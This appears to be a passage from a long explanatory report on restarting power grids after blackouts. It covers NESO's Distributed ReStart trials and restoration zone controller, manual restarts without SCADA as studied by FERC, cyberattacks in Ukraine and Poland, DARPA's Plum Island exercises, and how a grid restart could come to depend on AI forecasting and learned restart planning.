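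A problem with the circuit breakers delayed the trial from early 2022 by more than a year. A study found that when a breaker opened on such a weak network, current could jump the gap between its contacts again, and the resulting voltage could exceed what the breaker was built to withstand. Engineers first had to fit surge arresters and circuits that slow the rise in voltage. Planners who checked only whether the battery could energise the network might have missed this danger.

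For the first two days the engineers tested the sources on the battery's own site, and NESO's *Demonstration of Black Start from DERs (Live Trials Report) Part 3* (2023) gives the results. When the diesel generator took on 1.5 MW in one step, frequency fell by 2.5 Hz to the permitted minimum of 47.5 Hz. The battery took on 4 MW, the most the load bank could add at once, and stopped the fall within 20 to 60 milliseconds. With the battery at its tightest droop setting, frequency dipped only to about 49.65 Hz. NESO expects the battery could take on nearly its full 8 MW in one step, but the trial tested only half of that.

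A less successful test paired two sources that each followed a droop rule. Engineers connected one of the battery's four units in grid-following mode alongside the diesel generator, and the two outputs began to swing increasingly against each other. They disconnected the battery before anything tripped or broke. Of the ten combinations of settings they tried, the best made the battery respond to a one-second average of its measurements. NESO advises against using this arrangement as standard. Droop does not guarantee that sources will be stable together, so engineers have to test each combination.

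The tests moved to the wider network on 21 June. The battery energised two transformers that normally supply customers, together and separately, and then a solar farm. It also energised a 90 MVA transformer and the 132 kV line. Several attempts failed, and in one the battery's internal protection tripped even though engineers had used the point-on-wave relay. On 23 June engineers tried to energise the large transformer and the line from the battery and diesel generator together, but the system became unstable and the generator tripped. The same combination worked when they used the relay. A restart plan has to allow for such failures, which is one reason NESO wants an anchor that can start three times in a row.

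SP Energy Networks supplied the test network's usual customers through other routes and used the load bank in their place, so engineers could choose the size and timing of every load step. The trial didn't test cold load pickup, motors starting in people's homes, or rooftop solar reconnecting by itself a few minutes after power returns.

The simulations used to prepare the trials weren't always accurate either. Manufacturers' data on transformers were often missing, so engineers made assumptions, and NESO warns that computed and measured results may agree poorly. The American standard allows a restart plan to be approved on simulation alone, and these problems weaken the case for doing so. NESO recommends as much live testing of unusual switching sequences as practical.

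### From one zone to the transmission grid

Operators can expand a zone in more than one order. In NESO's outline of the process, the operator first restores supply to other generators, then to customers, and energises the transmission grid once the island is stable. Elsewhere, NESO recommends energising the large transformers and high-voltage lines before connecting ordinary customers, so that customers don't experience the resulting voltage dips. The first order gives customers power sooner, and their load helps damp disturbances. The second protects them from the riskiest switching, but the anchor may need a load bank until they are connected.

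In either case, the zone needs enough fault current for protective relays to work at the higher voltage. NESO estimates that relays on the 400 kV grid need a fault level of at least 250 MVA one second after a fault begins. It assumes a rotating generator still supplies three times its rating at that point. Generators of about 35 MVA on a 33 kV network would therefore provide about 100 MVA locally, but transformers and lines reduce how much of that reaches a fault at 400 kV. In NESO's worked example, adding an 85 MVA generator at 132 kV raises the fault level enough to meet the requirement.

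Batteries make this harder because their inverters limit current. A zone that ran entirely on batteries would need roughly three times the capacity to provide the same fault current. Even at 132 kV, engineers in the Redhouse trial had to make the relays on one line more sensitive so that they would detect a fault.

A single zone would therefore be more useful for starting a larger neighbouring power station on the 132 kV network, which would have enough capacity to energise the higher-voltage grid. In places without such a station, operators might join several zones first. Even a zone that supplies no customers can help by keeping substation batteries charged, so that staff can operate breakers remotely when power arrives from elsewhere.

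### Too many islands for the control room

Restarting from small generators takes more people than restarting from large ones. If each zone supplied 50–100 MW, it would take 10 to 20 zones to match the 1,000 MW that a single large power station could provide. NESO recommends at least two control engineers for each zone's plan, so these zones would need at least 20 to 40 engineers on duty at once, and more to cover shifts.

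Distribution operators would employ those engineers, and most have little experience of controlling frequency, which the system operator does in an ordinary restart. Under the project's design, the distribution operator would control frequency within each zone. People in the project's exercises discussed this change at length as a "letting go" of established responsibilities. NESO would still decide when each zone starts.

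NESO expected no rise in the minimum number of staff on duty, but more reliance on calling people in. This could be slow in a national blackout, because public telephone networks don't have enough backup power for restart work, according to NESO, and traffic lights and trains may not be working. An operator with several zones to start might have to choose one and leave the others until more engineers arrive.

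Operators also have to make fast decisions in each zone. Reconnecting customers in smaller blocks takes more switching steps, and at each step the operator has to check frequency, voltage and spare capacity while wind and solar output changes. For example, a 60 MW zone might have a 30 MW anchor generator that can pick up new load equal to 10% of its rating at a time. The first blocks could be no bigger than 3 MW, so reconnecting everyone would take about 20 steps. At ten minutes a step, that is more than three hours of continuous attention if no step fails.

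NESO concluded that a purely manual restart from local generators would be slow and difficult to manage. It therefore recommended a restoration zone controller, an automatic system that coordinates the sources within one zone. NESO expects that with this system one engineer could manage a zone, and an experienced one perhaps several, but it advised against assigning several zones to one engineer when operators first introduce the system.

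### How the restoration zone controller works

GE Digital built the prototype, one of four designs that the project commissioned from different companies. Staff still start the anchor generator, and the operator's own network software carries out most of the switching. The controller's main work begins once the anchor is running:

1. It checks measurements from the anchor to confirm that it has started and is stable enough to energise the network.
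2. It calculates how large a block of customers the zone can accept, using the spare capacity of the anchor and any other sources that can respond quickly.
3. As the block connects, it changes the output of a battery or load bank within a fraction of a second. NESO calls this fast balancing.
4. It then adjusts the slower sources so that the anchor and battery have room for the next block, which NESO calls slow balancing.
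5. When the zone is ready to join another network, it brings voltage and frequency into line. A separate synchronism-check relay closes the breaker.
6. After the connection, it can run the zone's sources as a single virtual power plant.

Fast balancing can limit the drop in frequency when an operator connects a large load. Suppose the anchor is a 30 MVA steam generator with an inertia of three seconds, and the operator connects a 10 MW primary substation. By the formula given earlier, frequency falls at 50 × 10 / (2 × 3 × 30), or about 2.8 Hz per second. It would reach 47.5 Hz in 0.9 seconds, probably before the steam turbine could respond. If a battery supplies the missing 10 MW after 0.2 seconds, the longest delay that NESO's specification allows, frequency falls by only about 0.56 Hz. The anchor can then take over the load gradually.

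A load bank can do the same job. The controller has it draw 10 MW beforehand, then switches it off as the customers connect, so the load on the generator changes little. This wastes fuel, but the extra demand is useful for a generator that can't run steadily at low output.

At Redhouse, engineers ran the first six days of tests without the controller, then tested it on 27 and 28 June. They disturbed the island by changing or tripping the diesel generator's output in steps of up to about 2 MW, and the controller compensated with the battery and load bank. It also managed the battery's charge and synchronised the island with the live grid before reconnection.

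This was a fairly easy test of fast balancing because the battery had already taken on 4 MW without the controller. The controller would matter most where the anchor is a slow steam or hydroelectric unit. A project with such an anchor and real customers would provide stronger evidence.

### Fixed rules, and what happens when they fail

The controller counts as fixed automation. NESO describes it as working from measurements, calculated margins and preset targets, and none of its functions needs a learned model. But NESO's requirements set out what a controller must do and leave the method to the supplier, who could add a learned forecast of demand or wind and still meet them. An operator that didn't want learned models would have to exclude them in its contract.

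If the controller stopped, the island would not necessarily collapse, because the power stations would keep their own governors and voltage regulators, and a battery can also respond directly to a change in frequency. But the zone would lose the coordination between them, so staff would have to connect demand in smaller blocks and telephone the stations to adjust output. NESO therefore wants distribution operators to train engineers in frequency control and have a backup voice link to each station.

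If a data link failed, a battery might keep following its last instruction while demand rose, leaving the anchor to cover the difference alone. NESO's detailed specification therefore covers communications monitoring and fail-safe behaviour. It also requires each link to be available 99.94% of the time, with no more than one break longer than ten seconds a year. The requirement for 72 hours of backup power matters more for a restart, because a link could meet those annual figures, which mostly reflect normal conditions, and still fail in the few hours after a blackout.

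In simulator tests, the expected communication delays did not disrupt control of the zone. The project's desk exercises in 2021 revealed less about failures because they assumed a working controller. Almost 200 people took part, including staff from all six of Britain's distribution companies, and they found no major obstacle. But NESO concluded that the exercise software would have to include equipment failures before anyone used it for training. When asked earlier whether the project would do a full study of possible failures and their effects, the team said it had not decided.

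### What happened after the trials

NESO opened its restart tenders to local generators before the project ended. The tender for south-east England began in June 2022 and one for the north began in October 2022. Both services were due to start in 2025. The project proposed that the system operator lead the buying until a review around December 2026, when the national deadlines for restoring customers take effect.

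Three independent engineers, Simon Harrison, Nick Jenkins and John Scott, reviewed the project in November 2022, before the Redhouse trial. They praised the work but placed it at level 7 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, where commercial service normally starts at 8 or 9. They thought it optimistic to expect the first zones to compete on price with established providers, and recommended financial support for early projects.

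Local generators play a modest role in NESO's modelling. In one scenario for 2050, they provide 5% of Britain's restart capability, against 32% from storage on the transmission grid and 29% from interconnectors. Their share rises to 15% if wind and solar farms can't take part in restarts. These projections rest on uncertain assumptions about cost, but they fit NESO's view that restoration zones should supplement large sources.

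The reviewers were also concerned that owners could withdraw conventional black-start stations before engineers had learned to run restoration zones in more complicated places, which would leave parts of the country short of restart capability.

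## Can people restart a grid without its control computers?

People could probably restart a grid without its control computers, but no country seems to have done it for a whole national grid. Ukrainian crews have restored power by hand after attackers disabled their control systems, but the grid around them was still live. North American utilities say they could also restart after a total blackout without SCADA or an EMS, and have described in some detail how they would do it.

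### What eight utilities told regulators

The review of nine North American restart plans, published in January 2016, left open what would happen if the control computers failed in the same emergency. This had become a practical question, because a cyberattack had cut off power in parts of Ukraine a month earlier. In autumn 2016, staff from FERC, NERC and the regional reliability bodies began a follow-up study, published in June 2017.

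They asked eight organisations to take part, and all agreed. The reviewers read their plans and procedures, visited each one, and worked through five kinds of failure with its staff:

- Some substations stop reporting to the control centre.
- Many substations stop reporting, for example because their batteries have run down.
- The whole SCADA system or EMS stops.
- Control centres can no longer exchange data with each other.
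- A generator needed for the restart loses its own control system.

All eight organisations said they could still carry out their plans. They said neither black-start units nor the generators that start next depend on SCADA or an EMS, and operators can join two islands without either system. Crews would drive to substations and do the work that operators normally do from a screen. A restart would take longer and need more people. Reconnecting customers would be especially laborious, because the control centre, the substation crews and the power stations would have to coordinate each block of customers by voice. The organisations thought full restoration after a widespread blackout might take more than a day even with working computers. The reviewers did not estimate the extra time.

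These are utilities' statements about their own readiness. Nobody in the study switched off the control computers and rebuilt a dead network. The reviewers chose organisations they considered competent and that had been through events such as blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters, so the average utility is probably less well prepared. Some of the eight had planned specifically for a restart without SCADA, while others relied on their general emergency arrangements. The reviewers kept all eight anonymous, so outsiders cannot compare a claim with a particular utility's record.

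### Working by voice and on paper

The utilities' claim is plausible because people can do most of the computers' work in the early hours of a restart. The table shows the methods the organisations described.

| Task | Usual tool | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Open or close a breaker | SCADA command | A crew at the substation, instructed by voice |
| Read voltage | SCADA measurement | Crew members read the meters and report by phone or radio |
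| Hold frequency | Governors, watched through SCADA | Governors, watched by power-station staff |
| Know which lines are live | Control-room display | Coloured pins or markers on paper diagrams |
| Track spare generating capacity | EMS | A spreadsheet for each island, with a laminated copy |
| Check whether the next step is safe | State estimator and failure analysis | Earlier simulations, or a model that engineers update by hand |

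Frequency is fairly easy to manage without a control centre, because staff at the power station that regulates it can read, correct and report it for the whole island. If that station's digital controls failed, operators would give the job to another generator or, if no other generator in the island could do it, rely on the other islands in their plan.

Voltage is harder, because somebody has to read it at each important substation. Some organisations send relay technicians, who can get detailed readings from modern digital relays. Current readings also need converting, because substation meters generally show amperes and control centres work in megawatts. For example, 500 amperes on a 230 kV line is √3 × 230,000 × 500, or about 200 MVA. Operators look such values up in printed tables, but they still have to work out how much of the 200 MVA is active power, in megawatts.

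Utilities also call extra shift supervisors into the control room, and some appoint scribes to record each step. Others assign "pinners", who mark on paper diagrams which breakers are closed and which lines are live. One organisation has a "communicator" who sorts the reports from crews, so that the operators directing the restart do not have to answer every call.

Engineers normally simulate each step of the restart plan in advance. During the restart, they can compare the simulated voltages with the ones crews report, and a large difference is a sign that something is wrong. If damage forces them off the planned route, engineers at some utilities can enter the reported readings into a power-flow model on an ordinary computer to test the next step.

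Restarting a grid without its control computers gets harder as the network grows. Once large islands start to join, operators need to know what would happen if any one of many lines or generators failed, and the answer changes with every step. One organisation hoped to build a model that staff could update by hand every few hours. But all eight organisations agreed that they would increasingly need SCADA and the EMS at this stage, and each has computer specialists who would try to repair these systems during the restart.

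Phasor measurement units might supply some of the data lost when SCADA fails. They record the voltage and current waves at major substations against a common clock, and most of the organisations received this data through a system separate from SCADA. The organisations mainly used it to study disturbances afterwards, though one was developing a way to estimate the grid's state from it. A separate system can keep running through a SCADA fault, but it still needs live substations and working communications.

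If operators don't know why the computers failed, they may keep the islands separate. Otherwise, a cyberattack or software fault that caused the blackout could black out everything they have restored. Separate islands need more reserve capacity in total, because each must cover the loss of its own largest generator. Suppose the largest generator running in each of two islands produces 100 MW. Each island must then hold back 100 MW, for a total of 200 MW. If the islands were joined, 100 MW would cover the loss of either generator, and the other 100 MW could supply customers.

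### How many people it takes

A utility with 40 substations on its restart routes would need 160 people a day to keep two at each substation around the clock on 12-hour shifts. If the restart lasted a week and nobody worked more than five shifts, it would need 224 people in total. Covering all 680 of Spain's transmission substations the same way would take 2,720 people a day.

The organisations in the FERC study said they had enough staff and would not need a crew at every substation, or for the whole restart. Once a skilled crew had finished switching at one site, some organisations would send it to the next and replace it with people who only take readings. These would be employees who normally maintain or build lines.

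One organisation has already sorted its substations into groups. Skilled staff would work day and night at base substations, inspect others on set routes, and visit the rest only for a reason such as storm damage. In the example above, ten base substations with two people each, plus ten two-person patrols covering three substations each, would need 80 people a day instead of 160. But the control centre would get older information. If a patrol takes an hour to visit its three sites, some voltage readings will be an hour old, while SCADA normally refreshes them every few seconds.

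Phone calls also take up staff time. If 40 crews each report every ten minutes in a one-minute call, the control centre has to handle 240 minutes of calls an hour, enough to occupy four people full-time.

Crews also have to live at these sites for days. Most would work 12-hour shifts, or up to 16 hours in an emergency. Many substations have heating and a cot or two, but generally not enough food, water or toilets for a long stay. Utilities plan to book hotels and deliver meals as they do after storms, but the reviewers warned that the hotels might also have no power.

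### Batteries, phones, roads and fuel

A crew at a substation still depends on the substation's battery, which powers the protective relays and the coils that open breakers when a fault occurs. The battery usually lasts eight hours, but crews can extend that by switching off equipment they do not need. If a crew arrives after four hours and halves the load, the battery lasts 12 hours in total. If the crew arrives after seven hours and halves the load, it lasts about nine.

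Most of the organisations expected traffic to delay crews. They try to assign people who live near their substations, and one has arranged for helicopters. Some have installed generators with their own fuel at every substation on the restart routes, and several keep portable generators and battery chargers. At substations without backup power, a slow start could leave crews unable to energise the equipment safely.

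Without SCADA, a restart depends on people being able to talk to each other. All eight organisations worried that mobile networks would be overloaded. They have satellite phones for reaching black-start stations, neighbouring operators and regional coordinators, but those who use them warned that many others would compete for the same capacity and that the delay makes conversation harder. Most reach their crews over private wireless networks that they own and maintain. Spain's operators had trouble reaching crews in April 2025 even though their control centres were working, so a restart run entirely by voice could have much more trouble.

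One organisation has planned for its black-start staff to start the unit on their own initiative and bring it up to speed if they cannot reach the control centre after a system-wide blackout. They connect it to the grid only when the operator tells them to.

Fuel supplies can fail for small reasons. A utility may have a priority contract with a supplier whose depot needs electricity to pump diesel into the delivery lorries. One organisation pointed out that the garage doors might also need power to let the lorries out. Diesel also deteriorates in storage, so some organisations test and treat it, or buy fuel that keeps longer.

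### Ukraine: crews restored power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies to open breakers, and about 225,000 customers lost power. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), by a US government team that interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations, reports that the attackers then wiped computers and disabled devices that linked substations to the control centres. The team concluded that the attackers were trying to obstruct the recovery.

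After the cyber attack on Ukraine's power grid, the companies switched to manual operation. At one of them, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC, through which North American utilities share information about threats. Behr and Sobczak (2016) reported in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls and that crews restored power by hand within six hours.

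This is strong evidence that crews can do without SCADA on a local network, but much weaker evidence that they can do without it in a black start. The high-voltage grid above the three companies stayed live, so crews could reconnect substations to a supply whose frequency others were already controlling. They did not have to start generators, energise a cranking path or balance an island. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on the power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of Ukraine's customers.

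Restoring the control systems took much longer than restoring the supply. Two months after the attack, all three companies were still operating under constraints, according to CISA. A utility that loses its computers may therefore need enough staff for months of partly manual work after it has restored power to every customer.

In Ukraine, attackers also took over the control computers for a time, which is worse than having none. CISA advises companies to make emergency plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. In a restart, crews would need to block remote commands before closing any breaker, or an attacker could undo their work remotely. Most substations have a switch that does this by transferring a breaker from remote to local control.

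A second attack, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, cut off a substation belonging to Ukrenergo, the national transmission operator. Staff switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to a presentation by Slowik (2018) on the malware used. The attackers had designed the malware to hinder recovery as well as to cause an outage. Crews again had a live grid to reconnect to, and this time they had only one substation to reconnect.

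### Plum Island: a black start with an attacker on the network

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, came closer to testing a black start under cyberattack. In 2016 it set up a programme, RADICS, to develop automated systems that would help engineers restore power within seven days of an attack too severe for utilities to handle alone. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes the resulting tools, test network and exercises.

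The exercises on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York, took place on a part of the island that researchers had separated from the wider grid. The one held from 1 to 7 November 2018 was set in a country that had been without power for weeks. CyberScoop reported that engineers from real utilities ran two mock utilities and used a generator to restart them substation by substation while coping with new attacks. Defense One (2018) reported that at one point a critical site could get power only from the utility that was still running, so cybersecurity researchers had to keep that utility's systems free of malware.

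Engineers worked with real equipment, including live 13.2 kV lines. E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* quotes an organiser as saying they wanted to make the exercise "as painful as possible" to find the limits of seven research projects. The scenario assumed that outside services were also unavailable. Michael Toecker, an engineer who helped lead the simulations, said in the Energy Cast podcast episode *Intelligence Island* that the team had to consider whether there would be any internet after a long outage.

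The exercises tested restarting the grid with substitute computers more than restarting it without any. For example, according to T&D World, the association of American electric cooperatives tested sensors and network monitoring designed to show operators the state of the grid when the usual systems and communications were down. Cybersecurity researchers were there to help, but an ordinary utility might not be able to reach such people after weeks without power.

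The low voltage made part of the task easier, because a kilometre of empty 13.2 kV line produces roughly a thousandth as much reactive power as the same length of 400 kV line. Engineers on Plum Island could practise switching, communication and coordination under attack, but they did not face the excess voltage that makes long cranking paths difficult.

By early 2021 DARPA had completed its seventh live exercise, and some of the tools were in use on parts of the US grid, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA's Rapid Power Grid Restoration Tech Goes Live* (2021). The U.S. Department of Energy has since turned the exercise into a training programme for utilities called Liberty Eclipse, which Idaho National Laboratory says closely copies the systems utilities use at work. Outside such exercises, no group of utilities has tried a restart without power, phones or the internet, as T&D World noted.

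### Poland: thirty sites out of reach, but no blackout

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. Local network operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating, so nobody had to restart anything. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer security incident team, concludes that the grid would have stayed stable even if all these farms had stopped.

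The damage matters more during a restart than in normal operation. A wind farm that nobody can control has little effect on a large grid, but a sudden rise in its output could black out a small electrical island again. Operators would therefore have to keep the farm disconnected or send someone to the site. Thirty farms could require up to thirty trips, because their substations normally have no staff.

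The attack also reached equipment that a manual restart would rely on. At two sites the attackers disabled digital protective relays so that they could not start again. At some others they damaged the computers used as local control screens. A crew that drives to such a substation may find that the local controls also depend on a computer that has failed. The Ukrainian companies were better off in this respect because they had kept their old controls.

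A second attack that day affected a heat and power plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. At about 7:00 the attackers stopped the industrial controllers that ran its steam turbine and water treatment, and locked them with a password. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), staff began recovery about half an hour later. They reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded the programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or power.

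The plant recovered quickly because staff had good copies of the software and knew how to install them. They did not run the turbine by hand. Power stations and newer substations will often need to recover by reinstalling software, since many of their functions now exist only as programs. A plant without usable backups might have had to wait for the manufacturer's engineers.

The quick response was also risky. Contractors were working at the plant, so its managers first thought one of them had made a mistake. The attackers remained in the plant's network until after 10:00, more than two and a half hours after the repairs began, and could have disrupted the controllers again. The reset also erased logs that investigators would have wanted. In a black start, operators would have to choose between restoring power quickly and finding out whether an attacker was still in the system.

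### What regulators have required since 2017

FERC staff made five non-binding recommendations in the 2017 study. Utilities should check their backup voice systems, plan for the extra people and their food and shelter, and extend backup power at important substations. They should also prepare analysis tools that work without SCADA, and practise restarting without it.

The current American restart standard, EOP-005-3, requires yearly restoration training but does not require staff to practise without SCADA or an EMS. NERC submitted it to FERC in March 2017 (McLellan, Keppeler and Singh, 2017, *Electric Reliability Update*), about three months before the study came out.

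In the same package, NERC submitted a revised standard that requires operators to have a backup for a control centre's functions in case they lose the centre. The backup protects against a fire or flood at one building, but probably less well against a software fault or cyberattack, because it may run the same programs.

European rules go further on equipment. The EU's 2017 emergency code requires the voice links used for restoration and the substations essential to the restart plan to keep working for at least 24 hours without outside power. Britain is asking its generators to withstand 72 hours. Longer-lasting backup power would give crews more time to reach their sites, but it is not evidence that they could carry out the restart by voice once there.

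### Have operators lost the skill?

Nobody seems to have measured how well today's grid staff can work by hand compared with earlier generations. The best available evidence is about how they train. FERC's reviewers found that most of the eight organisations had trained operators to handle a loss of SCADA in normal operation but had not included it in their restart drills. These were experienced utilities that all said they could restart without SCADA.

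Most utilities train on simulators that reproduce the normal control-room screens. Operators can become very good at restarting the grid with working screens without ever practising a restart in which they must work out the state of the grid from phone calls. The reviewers suggested switching off the simulator's remote control and monitoring while training staff enter each manual step behind the scenes to see whether it would have worked. This would cost little, but it would not train field crews.

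A few of the organisations had run drills without SCADA by 2016, and these revealed practical problems. Staff improved their forms for recording meter readings after trying to use them. The organisations also decided that crews might need security escorts, and that employees who do not normally work in substations needed regular refresher training. One utility made videos of particular substations so that staff could learn where the meters were before being sent there in an emergency.

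These findings are nine years old. Exercises such as Liberty Eclipse may have improved the situation since, but retirements may have worsened it, because the staff most likely to remember working without remote control are also the closest to retiring. A utility could test itself by turning off the control-room screens and timing a crew as it isolates a spare line, energises it on spoken instructions and reports the readings.

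## Where is AI entering grid control, and how could a restart come to depend on it?

Grid operators already use learned models, mostly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Tools that advise control-room staff are newer, and many are still pilots. No operator seems to rely on a learned model to restart a grid, but a restart could come to depend on one without anyone deciding that it should.

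Operators depend on a model during a restart only if the work stops without it. If they lose an accurate forecast but can go back to an older one and continue with larger safety margins, they were using the model without depending on it.

### What operators use in 2026

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in grid control. Open Climate Fix, the British non-profit that developed the Quartz Solar forecast, announced in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* that NESO's control room now uses the tool in daily operations. The developer claims that it is 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's earlier solar forecasts, has halved large errors and saves about £30 million a year in balancing costs.

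A forecast error that a national grid absorbs easily can be serious in a small island. If a 60 MW restoration zone includes solar panels producing 15 MW, a 20% error in the solar forecast is 3 MW. If the zone's 30 MW anchor generator can pick up 10% of its rating at a time, that error is as large as the biggest block of customers it can reconnect in one step.

Planners also use learned models. ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists methods for operating and planning a grid. It covers grid operators in general, so Texas does not necessarily use every method listed. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, announced in April 2025 that it would work with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, on processing applications to connect new power stations. Planning tools pose little risk to a restart if they produce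 a plan that engineers can print and check with ordinary simulations.

AI tools that advise control room operators are mostly at the pilot stage. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes innovation projects with Tapestry and other partners to bring AI into decisions about which power stations should run. A related NESO project, *AI First design discovery and prototyping*, is still at the prototype design stage. ERCOT says only that decision-support systems "can assist" its operators with recommendations. The UK government has suggested a more ambitious project, still only an idea, to train models on records of real grid operations and create the "world's most experienced control room operator".

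Operators want help because their work is growing. NESO's control room issued over 200,000 balancing instructions in June 2025, ten times as many as in December 2023, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026). Kroposki (2025), of the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, points out in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that even ordinary weather can set off large numbers of alarms. Kroposki presents generative AI as the next control-room technology after the calculator, the computer and the internet.

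Industry bodies are interested but cautious. A NERC white paper on machine learning in real-time operations links interest in these tools to the growing complexity of the grid, according to the American Public Power Association. From 2022 to 2024, a working group at CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, considered whether learned models could relieve operators of excess data. In Europe, ENTSO-E (2025) has asked the European Commission to support "safe deployment of AI tools" and a mandatory system for sharing energy data.

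Direct control by AI is most advanced outside the control room. The UK government lists electric vehicle charging among the tasks that AI already manages in Britain, although it calls adoption uneven. Managed charging affects a restart because it changes how much power customers draw when supply returns. A thousand home chargers at 7 kW each would draw 7 MW if they all started together. British rules make new home chargers wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they start, which spreads out the increase but does not reduce the final total.

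Suppose a distribution operator sizes its blocks assuming that a charging company's model will keep most cars waiting to charge. If the model is unavailable after a blackout, a block could draw far more power than planned and stop the anchor generator. The operator would be depending on another company's model, and might not know it.

### Research on learned restart planning

Researchers have gone further than operators by training models to choose the restart steps themselves. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent repeatedly tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that earn more of a numerical reward. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), a review of methods for restarting local networks, explains that reinforcement learning is appealing because it can produce decisions directly, while other kinds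 of machine learning make predictions. The agent can be rewarded, for example, for restoring customers sooner or supplying more of them.

In the common form called Q-learning, the agent estimates the value of each action in each situation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state of the network, a is an action such as closing a breaker, and r is the immediate reward. The last term is the value of the best action available in the next state, s′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

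Suppose an island has a battery storing 8 MWh, a village that uses 4 MW, and a solar farm that could supply 3 MW once someone energises the line to it. If operators immediately supply the village from the battery alone, it receives 8 MWh over two hours. They could instead spend the first hour connecting the farm, which earns no reward. The battery then has to supply only 1 MW and lasts eight hours, so the village receives 32 MWh if the sun keeps shining. With γ set to 1, the agent should learn to value the first action at 8 and the second at 32, and so to connect the farm first.

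A real network has too many states to list. Thirty breakers, each open or closed, give more than a billion combinations. A deep Q-network therefore uses a neural network to estimate the values. Graph reinforcement learning also gives the model a map of which lines connect which substations, which may help it adapt when a line is out of service.

The review distinguishes model-based agents, which use an explicit model of how the network will respond, from model-free agents, which do not. It describes model-free methods as more robust, because an accurate model is hard to build. But model-free agents still have to learn by trial and error, and training them on a real network would mean blacking out customers. In practice they learn in a simulator, so its errors carry over into what they learn. The simulations behind the Distributed ReStart trials were not always accurate.

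An agent also needs to know the state of the network at every step. Researchers can supply every voltage and breaker position in a simulation, but after a real blackout many readings would be missing or out of date. A convincing test would therefore hide a large share of the measurements, delay others, and compare the agent with a conventional planner under the same conditions.

Conventional planners can handle much of this work without learning. *A Black Start Strategy for Hydrogen-integrated Renewable Grids with Energy Storage Systems* (2025) chooses the order in which to start power stations by minimising a sum over all of them:

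sum of (full output − start-up power) × start time

The available supply must always cover the start-up power of the stations being started. Suppose a black-start unit can spare 40 MW. A 300 MW gas station needs 5 MW to start and produces power after one hour. A 500 MW coal station needs 38 MW and takes eight hours. Together they need 43 MW, so one has to wait. If the gas station goes first, the coal station's net output of 462 MW (500 minus 38) is delayed by one hour, and the sum is 462 MWh. If the coal station goes first, the gas station's net output of 295 MW (300 minus 5) is delayed by eight hours, and the sum is 2,360 MWh, so the gas station should start first.

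With dozens of stations the calculation needs a computer, but engineers can still read the rule and its limits and see which limit determined the order. They can also run the calculation before a blackout and print the result. A learned agent might produce a better plan when conditions change quickly, but the reason for a particular step would be much harder to find.

### Losing the restart order

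An operator could lose the ability to restart a grid without AI if only a model could produce the restart sequence. American operators must keep a written plan in their control rooms, so this could not happen suddenly. More likely, the written plan would fall out of use over time. A model can account for current outages, wind and battery charge, while a printed plan describes the grid as it was at the last review. If the model gave better results for a few years, staff would have little reason to keep the printed plan usable.

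Restarting from many small sources would add to the pressure to use AI. Twenty blocks of customers can be connected in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and the best one changes with the weather. A simple rule such as "smallest safe block first" is usually good enough. But if a utility sized its batteries and staff assuming that a model would always find a nearly perfect order, a simple rule might no longer be enough.

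### Measurements and messages that pass through AI

Operators could still direct a restart while relying on AI models for what they see and hear. Alarm filtering is an obvious place to start, because a large blackout produces more alarms than anyone can read. A learned filter that hides an important alarm would leave operators confident in a false picture of the grid.

Filling in missing data is riskier still, because a blank on the screen would prompt someone to send a crew to check. Suppose a model infers the positions of breakers at substations that have stopped reporting, and is right 99% of the time. If a cranking path depends on 40 inferred positions and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is only about 67%.

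A restart could also come to depend on AI for spoken communication, if utilities use it to transcribe calls from field crews or to translate between control rooms in different countries. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of draft examples for the EU's AI law, treats a live translation tool in transport as high-risk because control centres and drivers need it to understand each other. Spain's restart in 2025 required close coordination with France, Portugal and Morocco, so a similar tool could become just as important between grid operators.

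### Device software and staff practice

Relays, inverters and power-station controllers run on software that manufacturers update. If AI writes some of that software and engineers test and freeze it, the device is still fixed automation, because its behaviour does not depend on a model. Dependence on AI would arise when something breaks. In Poland in December 2025, staff recovered a heat and power plant by reloading its control programs from backups. If only an AI tool could repair the programs, or if the manufacturer's update service accepted them only after an AI check, the plant might have to wait for that tool or service.

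AI-written updates could also put the same fault into many devices at once, as human-written updates can. Outsiders can hardly judge how common AI-written updates are, because manufacturers rarely publish how they write their device software.

Staff could get out of practice even if every device kept working. Wills writes in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants* that AI tools already help power companies spot failing equipment, plan maintenance and make decisions faster. Operators who mostly approve recommendations will make fewer decisions themselves. Most of the utilities that FERC studied were already running restart drills that didn't include losing their control computers.

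The problem would get worse as new recruits replaced operators who learned the job before the tools arrived. If 7% of operators left each year, only about half of that experienced group would remain after ten years. The change would be hard to notice in normal operation, since the grid might run better than before. Losing them would also make the other kinds of dependence more dangerous, because experienced staff are the most likely to recognise a bad restart order or an impossible voltage reading.

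### AI services can disappear overnight

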